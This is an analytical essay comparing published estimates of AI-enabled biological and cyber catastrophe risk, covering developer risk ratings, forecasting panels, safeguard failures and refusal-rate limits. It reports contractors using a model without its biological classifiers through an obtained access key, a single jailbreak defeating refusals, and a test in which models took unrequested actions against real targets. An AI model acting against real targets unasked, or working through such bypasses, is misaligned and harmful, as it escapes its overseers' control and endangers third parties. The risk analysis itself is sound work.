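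Even so, the gap probably added little risk by itself. Righetti estimates that 0.03 STEM graduates per million attempt a biological attack each year. At that rate, 50,000 contractors would produce one attempt in about 670 years, or one in about 67 years at his rate for biologists, which is ten times higher. Anthropic adds that most of the conversations were short. Righetti's rates would be far too low only if someone had known about the gap and sought out the work because of it.

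The discovery matters more for what it implies about other estimates. Anthropic says it has raised the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". An estimate of residual risk normally assumes that the safeguards are running. If there is a probability q that they aren't, the expected harm is:

R = (1 − q) × R_on + q × R_off

In the worked example of Clymer and colleagues' method, the assistant adds 350 expected deaths a year with safeguards and 2,025 without them, and the developer's limit is 500. If there is a 10% chance (q) that the safeguards are off for everyone, the expected figure rises to about 518, which is over the limit. The figure reaches the limit when q is about 9%. If a failure affects only some users, q is the fraction of attackers who are in the affected group. This can be much larger than the fraction of all users in that group if attackers look for the weak point.

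Red-team tests can't measure q, because the testers attack safeguards that are switched on. A developer could estimate q from regular checks on every route to the model and from its record of past failures. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also left q out of its 0.4% estimate of the risk with safeguards and DNA screening, because it had to assume that these measures were in place.

The time Anthropic took to notice is also a problem for the safety case. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation of a total failure of safeguards, the developer has two months to notice before it needs to act. Anthropic took eleven months, partly because the same setting had suppressed the records that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic learned of a second failure only through an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained an access key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview without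 its biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic ended this access within a day of learning about it.

### No rating for cyber misuse

Anthropic's ratings cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research and the risk that its models themselves cause harm, but not people using the models for cyberattacks. The August report has no chapter, rating or threshold for offensive cyber capability, according to the security blog rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Zvi thinks the reasoning is that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but he still finds the omission odd.

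Cyber incidents did affect Anthropic's rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. In July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. In ten of the runs, the models took action against real targets, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic then raised the rating from very low to low.

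The rate of ten runs in 122, about 8%, comes from one challenge with the usual safeguards removed, and nobody had asked the models to attack those targets. It isn't a probability of cyber misuse, because a criminal would be using the model on purpose and with classifiers running.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations, fraud, biological misuse and other activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases are the most notable ones, and Anthropic says they are not typical. They show what kinds of misuse happen, but not how often, because there is no count of all attempts, including undetected ones.

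### Harm lines, capability levels and refusal rates

Developers publish numbers and formal thresholds, but most of these are not estimates of risk. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, sets how large a loss must be to count, not how likely it is. Righetti says that the expected damage in his main AI scenario, $120 billion a year in the abstract on GovAI's website, meets that definition. Two models that could each cause a $200 billion loss would both be capable of harm above the threshold, even if the yearly chance were 0.001% for one and 10% for the other, which would make their expected damage $2 million and $20 billion a year.

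Righetti's $120 billion is an average over many years without an epidemic and a few with an enormous one. In his simulation, an epidemic kills about 1.33 million people, a loss of roughly $12 trillion at his value per life. Any such epidemic would be far above the threshold, so the question is whether its yearly probability is 1% or much lower.

Capability levels also differ from probabilities, because they describe what a model might be able to do rather than how likely anyone is to misuse it. For example, according to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

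Many of the results behind such judgements come from written tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These tests are easy to compare between companies, but a doubled score doesn't mean that an attack is twice as likely. In Anthropic's planning trial, Claude Opus 4 raised the average score 2.5-fold, yet nobody produced a plan free of critical errors.

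A measured refusal rate has a similar weakness. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests. If it answers the other 1% at random, someone who needs 90 answers and asks each question once will get about one. But if the 1% all come from a single jailbreak, someone who knows it may get all 90. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, and it doesn't measure how many people are trying to get harmful answers.

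### RAND's mitigations

In August 2026, RAND looked beyond AI companies and proposed nine measures to reduce biological risk. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes them in four groups: controlling access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attackers. Axios reports no figure for how much any of them would lower the risk.

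One proposal is to let only legitimate scientists use the biological data most open to misuse. This would address specialized biological design tools as well as chatbots, but it could slow research in a field where most data is freely available. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Axios that AI hasn't yet crossed most dangerous thresholds.

RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, since an attacker who expects a quick response has less reason to try. In Righetti's model, preparedness would then lower both the share of people who attempt an attack and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. If it cut each by 20%, an invented figure, the yearly risk would fall by 36%, compared with 20% if an analyst counted only the effect on the outbreak.

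*Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo et al., 2026) summarizes a workshop that RAND and the organization Helena held on the same subject earlier in the year. The 22 participants worked in small teams to develop mitigation strategies and identify what each would depend on, how it might fail and who would be responsible. A government needs these details to carry out a measure, but it also needs at least a rough estimate of how much risk each measure removes to choose between them on a limited budget.

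Brent and McKelvey (2025), also at RAND, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that current safety assessments are too optimistic and that developers put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words. In their tests, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They warn that a false sense of security makes the use of biological weapons more likely.

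The size of the increase in likelihood depends on what share of people could follow such guidance. In Active Site's trial, only about one novice in twenty completed the core laboratory tasks with help from newer models, and the internet-only group did about as well. This is evidence against Brent and McKelvey's view for beginners, although a determined attacker might practise for much longer than the trial's eight weeks. The dispute is about the size of the effect, which words such as "increase" don't specify.

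### The case for words, and the reply

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before publishing a probability. Anthropic says it can't easily judge from test results how much a model would help real attackers, because it doesn't know who they would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and it has to test stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Readers could take a single figure as more certain than it is. Publishing a probability for each way around the safeguards might also help attackers by showing them which is most likely to work.

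Neither reason rules out publishing a range for the total. A range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 is so wide that it would hardly mislead anyone about its precision. Righetti kept sensitive parts of his reasoning secret but still published his results. A developer could do the same and let a trusted outsider examine the secret parts.

Nobody outside the company can tell what would make a verbal rating wrong. Zvi points out that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low", so when Anthropic corrected its February rating, it might have raised its estimate by 10% or multiplied it by ten. For misalignment, it raised the rating to "low" while saying that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web reports that senior people at the company had argued both ways. A published range could have shown that disagreement.

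A rating can also stay the same while the risk increases. In February, Anthropic said its stronger models might be able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It later judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed that threshold, according to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, but kept the risk rating at "very low but not negligible". Better safeguards may have offset the extra capability, or the risk may have tripled and still counted as "very low".

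Outsiders can check the reasoning behind a rating, even if they can't check the rating itself. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) does this for another part of the February report. METR had access to some unpublished material and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. That review doesn't cover chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) describes Anthropic's August argument about those weapons as less formal than the one about misalignment, which makes it harder to examine step by step. Zvi finds "low, but not negligible" reasonable for now. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the reports but hasn't asked for one.

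A published probability would also be hard to verify because such catastrophes are so rare, but people could check it for consistency without waiting for one to happen. They could multiply the probabilities of the individual steps, work out how many threat actors the number implies, compare it with Righetti's estimate, and see how much it changes if a safeguard fails.

Developers could also publish more of what they can measure. rud.is describes the labels as the least interesting part of the August report and the accounts of specific failures as the most useful, because they are falsifiable. Anthropic has said that fixing privately discovered jailbreaks took longer than it had hoped. Publishing how many days those fixes took, and the share of traffic on which the classifiers were running, would replace two of the guesses in a calculation like Clymer and colleagues'.

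## How far apart the estimates are

The table below compares the range Anthropic gave in August for novel weapons with other published estimates. It leaves out Anthropic's verbal ratings, which can't be listed as probabilities, and Clymer and colleagues' safety case, whose risk figures are hypothetical.

| Source and date | Outcome counted | Actors covered | Period | Without the AI capability | With it, before mitigation | After mitigation | Range | Method |
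|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | | | | | | | | |
| Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025 | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | All human causes, accidents included | 2028 | 0.3%, with expected AI progress | 1.25% or 1.5% | 0.4% | On a chart only | Expert medians |
| Forecasting Research Institute, second panel | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | All human causes, accidents included | 2028 | 0.3%, then 0.2%, with expected AI progress | 0.7% or 1.3% | None given | Middle half of first answers: 0.005–1% | Panel medians |
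| Righetti, 2025 | Epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | Lone attackers, groups of up to five | Any one year | 0.15% | 1.05% | None given | 0.02–1.4%, then 0.15–12.75% | Six-parameter model |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Novel weapon, at least ten times the damage of COVID-19 | About ten threat actors | A decade | None given | 0.005–2%, safeguards not stated | None given | As given | Product of three ranges |
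| Biological and cyber together | | | | | | | | |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or similar | Anyone using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 2025–2030 | None given | 21%, with existing safeguards | 12% | 15.1–27.5% for the 21% | Delphi means |
| Cyber | | | | | | | | |
| Halstead and Righetti, July 2026 | A worm costing $10 billion or more | Anyone | 2026 | 12% (experts), 5% (superforecasters) | 41%, 15% | None given | On a chart only | Survey medians |
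| Halstead and Righetti, July 2026 | All damage from data-damaging worms | Anyone | 2026 | $15 billion, $10 billion | $67 billion, $33 billion | None given | On a chart only | Survey medians |
| *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, July 2026 | All cybercrime losses | Anyone | Any one year | $500 billion | $67.9 billion more | $39.3 billion more with filters, $0.32 billion more with vetted users | $13.6–135.8 billion for the $67.9 billion | Formula with assumed inputs |

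### Common units

The next table gives annual figures, calculated as if the risk were constant over each study's period. Calculating expected deaths also requires a death toll. The epidemic panel gave only a minimum of 100,000 deaths, so the table uses the 1.33 million deaths per epidemic that Righetti's results imply.

| Estimate | Calculation | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic panel, no condition | 0.3% × 1.33 million | 4,000 deaths |
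| Epidemic panel, AI capability, before mitigation | 1.25% × 1.33 million | 16,600 deaths |
| Epidemic panel, AI capability, after mitigation | 0.4% × 1.33 million | 5,300 deaths |
| Righetti, baseline | His simulation | 2,000 deaths |
| Righetti, AI capability, before mitigation | His simulation | 14,000 deaths |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | 0.005–2%, divided by 10 | 0.0005–0.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues, existing safeguards | 1 − 0.79^(1/5) | 4.6% |
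| Saeri and colleagues, further mitigation | 1 − 0.88^(1/5) | 2.5% |

The estimate of 5,300 deaths a year after mitigation depends heavily on the death toll per epidemic, which is taken from another source. If every epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people, the estimate would be 400 deaths a year.

Some figures that look comparable measure different things. The experts' $67 billion for worms is the total damage from one kind of malware, including damage that would happen without AI, while the $67.9 billion for cybercrime is what a single model adds across ten kinds of attack. The 2.5% a year from Saeri and colleagues and the epidemic panel's 0.4% are both after mitigation, but they aren't comparable either, because an event that causes only financial losses can count toward the first.

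Biological and cyber harm can both be expressed in dollars. Righetti values the deaths that AI adds in his main scenario at about $100 billion a year, the same order of magnitude as the $67.9 billion for cybercrime. But the cyber losses would occur every year, while in his model about 99 years out of 100 have no epidemic.

### The epidemic panel and the lone-attacker model

The two closest baselines are the panel's 0.3% and Righetti's 0.15%. Righetti counts epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people and the panel counts those that kill at least 100,000, but this difference barely affects the comparison. The 90% interval for Righetti's death toll starts at 100,000, so about 95% of his epidemics would meet the panel's threshold. Counting only those lowers his estimate to 0.14%.

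The choice of actors matters much more. The panel's figure includes accidents, states and large groups, and the institute hasn't published a breakdown. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports forecasts that allow a rough one, made by superforecasters in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They expected 0.038 bioweapon attacks by non-state actors with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, and 0.15 by states, so non-state actors account for about a fifth of the expected attacks. They also expected 0.68 laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people, compared with two bioweapon attacks of that size. If that ratio also holds for larger events, accidents make up about a quarter of attacks and accidents combined.

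Applying these shares to the panel's figure gives 0.3% × 0.75 × 0.2, or about 0.045% a year for deliberate attacks by non-state actors. The different definitions alone would make Righetti's estimate nearly seven times lower than the panel's, but it is only about two times lower. The remaining factor of three is a difference in judgement in the opposite direction, as Righetti is more worried about lone attackers than the panel's 0.3% seems to imply. This difference in judgement may be larger, since "non-state" also covers organizations with hundreds of members.

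This breakdown is crude, and the tournament can also be used to support Righetti. The superforecasters expected 0.038 non-state attacks over 28 years, which comes to 0.14% a year, the same as his matched figure. Their total for state and non-state attacks comes to 0.67% a year, more than twice the panel's 0.3% for all human causes.

### Two more pairs

The tournament also asked about an event similar to the one covered by Anthropic's range for novel weapons. The estimates of COVID-19 deaths that Anthropic and Righetti cite run from 7 million to 20 million, so a catastrophe ten times as deadly would kill 70 million to 200 million people. The tournament asked about an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, within five years. The superforecasters' median probability was 4% by 2100, and the biological risk experts' was 10.25%. Over 78 years, these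 are equivalent to 0.05% and 0.14% a year.

Both are within Anthropic's range of 0.0005% to 0.2% but near the top, at five and 14 times its logarithmic midpoint of 0.01%. Some of the gap comes from differing definitions, since the tournament's question covers any actor and the whole century. Still, the comparison somewhat supports Zvi's complaint that Anthropic's range is too low.

The survey most comparable to Saeri and colleagues' is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability, and the median superforecaster 70%, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. These are equivalent to about 3.9% and 4.8% a year. Saeri and colleagues' respondents gave 4.6% a year under existing measures, for weapons and cyberattacks alone and with a death threshold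 of 1 million instead of 50.

An event that is much harder to reach should be much less likely. The two surveys do share the $100 billion threshold, and some of Saeri and colleagues' respondents may have added up losses over five years. Apart from that, the two panels disagree by a wide margin, and the differences in their definitions make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Whether the ratios agree better

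Absolute estimates of risk depend on how many people want to do harm, which nobody knows. If a study's figure for that number is off by the same factor with and without AI, the error cancels when one risk estimate is divided by the other. Estimates of this ratio should therefore differ less between studies than estimates of absolute risk.

At first sight they do.

| Estimate, before mitigation | Assumed AI capability | Ratio to baseline |
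|---|---|---|
| Epidemic panel | AI matches the best team of virologists on a test | 5 |
| Epidemic panel | Half of non-experts can make influenza virus | 4.2 |
| Second panel | 25% of novices finish core laboratory tasks, compared with 5% without AI | 2.3 |
| Righetti | 11% of STEM graduates can make influenza virus, compared with 1% | 7 |
| Righetti's six expert reviewers | Same | 3 |
| Worm survey, experts | 25% of moderately skilled hackers can write elite exploits | 3.5 |
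| Worm survey, superforecasters | Same | 3 |

The ratios are all between about 2 and 7, while the baselines range from 0.15% to 12%. But the baselines cover both worms and epidemics, and there is no reason to expect those to be equally likely. Within biology, the levels agree at least as well as the ratios. The epidemic panel's 1.25% is close to Righetti's 1.05%, although their baselines differ by a factor of two.

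The ratio for worms slightly understates the increase, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The experts' increase from 12% to 41% corresponds to about a fourfold increase in the expected number of attacks. Ordinary cybercrime doesn't fit the pattern, with a central estimate of only a 14% increase, partly because so much of it already happens without advanced AI.

The comparison is fairer if both studies assume the same AI capability. Under the epidemic panel's assumption, with half of each of the three groups able to make influenza virus and his other AI inputs unchanged, Righetti's model gives 0.138 expected epidemics a year, or a 13% chance of at least one. The panel's estimate is 1.25%. If "non-experts" means only STEM graduates, and 1% of everyone else succeeds, the model's estimate falls to 3.6%, still almost three times the panel's.

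Although the two studies' ratios, 4 and 7, are fairly close, Righetti's figures imply that widespread laboratory skill would be far more dangerous than the panel thought. The panelists may have expected fewer people to try, or more of them to fail at other steps. Replacing Righetti's 26% for novices' operational success with 10%, the panel's median estimate of the share of STEM graduates who could obtain the genetic material, lowers the 13% to about 5%.

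The two estimates do agree for smaller changes in skill. In Righetti's model, an elevenfold rise in STEM graduates' laboratory success triples the risk if nothing else changes. In the second panel, a fivefold rise in novices' success corresponds to a little more than a doubling of risk. In both cases, risk grows roughly with the square root of novice skill.

The ratios may also be similar because people asked to imagine a worrying test result simply multiply their first answer by three or five, whatever the test was. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that several quite different capabilities led to increases of similar size.

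### How each method treats safeguards

Respondents to the epidemic panel and the worm survey judged hypothetical policies. The worm survey's descriptions were fairly precise, including the level of security around the model's weights and the names of the companies that would get early access. Saeri and colleagues gave the least detail, with one sentence about pragmatic and cost-effective efforts.

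Anterola and colleagues used assumed multipliers instead of such judgements, and they call their numerical results a "transparent first-pass calibration rather than final forecasts". Righetti leaves out new safeguards. Only the safety case measures how hard a safeguard is to overcome, in hours of a red team's time, but its developer and measurements are imaginary.

None of the four after-mitigation numbers in the first table (the panel's 0.4%, Saeri and colleagues' 12%, and the two dollar figures for cybercrime) is based on a test of a real safeguard. Anthropic has run such tests, including jailbreak bounties, and they inform its rating for known weapons, but that rating is not numerical.

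The estimated reductions also differ in size. Safety filters cut the harm that AI adds to cybercrime by 42% compared with unfiltered public access, and by 71% compared with open weights. The second comparison is closer to the epidemic panel's, because the panel's measures, which cut the added risk by about 89%, included keeping weights closed. DNA screening, which has no equivalent in cybercrime, could explain the difference between 71% and 89%. It's just as possible that both figures are wrong, and nothing in either study would show whether they are.

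### Who gives the numbers

The 2022 tournament shows how much an estimate can depend on who is asked. It ran from June to October with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialized in biological risk. The two groups' medians are below.

| Question | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
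| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Bioweapon attacks with over 1,000 deaths by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Bioweapon attacks with over 100,000 deaths by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Laboratory escapes with over 1,000 deaths by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

Experts usually gave higher risk estimates than superforecasters. For engineered pathogens, the gap widens with the severity of the outcome, from a factor of 2.6 to a factor of 100. But superforecasters gave higher estimates for natural catastrophes, laboratory escapes and the largest bioweapon attacks, and they were also more pessimistic in the 2026 survey of AI-driven harm.

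Some of the experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median was zero bioweapon attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, yet they gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill about 80 million people by 2100. The two answers can still be consistent, because the second question covers another 50 years and includes other causes, such as accidents. The institute suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the specific ways a disaster could happen.

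Only seven of the 14 experts completed the final survey, which supplied the figures on extinction and on deaths of 10% of humanity. In the comments under the post, which the institute wrote with the researcher Bridget Williams, a reader asked whether recruitment had favoured people who worry about catastrophe. A team member replied that it probably had, because several recruitment channels had links to the study of existential risk.

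Superforecasters and experts did not converge on the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen. Between the first and last surveys, the superforecasters' estimate fell by a factor of about ten, while the experts' rose slightly. The organizers had kept this question out of the team discussions for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, so the result doesn't directly test whether discussion narrows disagreement.

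Groups can disagree just as much when they use a model. Righetti cites two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, who reached very different conclusions from similar models. His reviewers became less certain as the questions moved further from things that can be counted. Their typical 90% range spanned a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

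### Asking about very small probabilities

Righetti also cites research on how hard it is to tell very low probabilities apart. A person may be able to say that an epidemic attack is rare but, with little feedback to learn from, have no good way to decide between once in 1,000 years and once in 10,000. Those two answers differ by a factor of ten in expected deaths.

In the worm survey, the damage estimates depended on the format of the question. Halstead and Righetti estimated baseline damages in two ways from the same wave of respondents. Asking for the probability of each band of total damage gave results six to ten times as high as multiplying the chance of a $10 billion attack by a range of costs.

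The question about total damage also covers smaller worms and repeat attacks, so answers to it should be somewhat higher. Halstead and Righetti don't think smaller worms explain such a large gap, because the largest attacks should do most of the damage. The tiny probabilities people give for the top band, $1 trillion to $10 trillion, matter more. If damage in that band averages $3 trillion, an answer of 0.1% adds $3 billion a year and an answer of 0.003% adds $90 million, and few people have a considered view on which is right.

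Respondents saw the totals that their answers implied and could change them, but the problem remained. The statistical details mattered little by comparison. When Halstead and Righetti tried two shapes for the uncertainty in their risk model, the median damages typically changed by less than 20%.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is a slow way to tell which estimates are right. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects forecasts from a crowd, asked whether a state would carry out a disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure before July 2026. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and no such attack happened. That outcome was likely whether the true chance was 4% or 0.4%. Someone who initially considered the two figures equally plausible would need about 63 independent questions of this kind, all resolved "no", to favour the lower one by ten to one.

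### Shared authors and shared sources

Agreement between estimates is stronger evidence when the people who made them worked separately, but many of these people didn't. Righetti wrote the lone-attacker model and co-wrote the epidemic panel study, whose other authors include people he thanks for discussing his own report with him. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, he and Halstead also co-wrote both the worm report and the study of global cybercrime damages. Anterola and colleagues took their $500 billion baseline from that study.

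The estimates also draw on overlapping data. Righetti used the epidemic panel's answers to set several of his inputs. The five superforecasters who reviewed his model were recommended by the Forecasting Research Institute for their high-quality answers in that same panel. Righetti says he didn't know their views beforehand, so he couldn't have chosen them for agreeing with him, but their answers and the panel's still aren't independent evidence.

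Readers may also give an estimate more weight when other papers reuse it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the future risk of biological catastrophe, while warning that they aren't necessarily correct. A probability that appears in both the paper and the tournament is therefore a single estimate.

Overlap of this kind is normal in a small field. It reduces how much each new estimate adds, but it doesn't mean that any of them is biased. For example, five estimates whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are about as informative as 1.7 independent ones (5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7). The 0.5 is invented for illustration, as nobody has measured the real correlation.

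The epidemic panel and Righetti's model also both frame the danger as novices learning to make influenza virus. If the main risk comes from trained teams with specialized biological design tools, neither scenario would cover it. Saeri and colleagues recruited a separate panel and used none of these models, so their estimate is probably the most independent, though it is also the hardest to compare with the rest.
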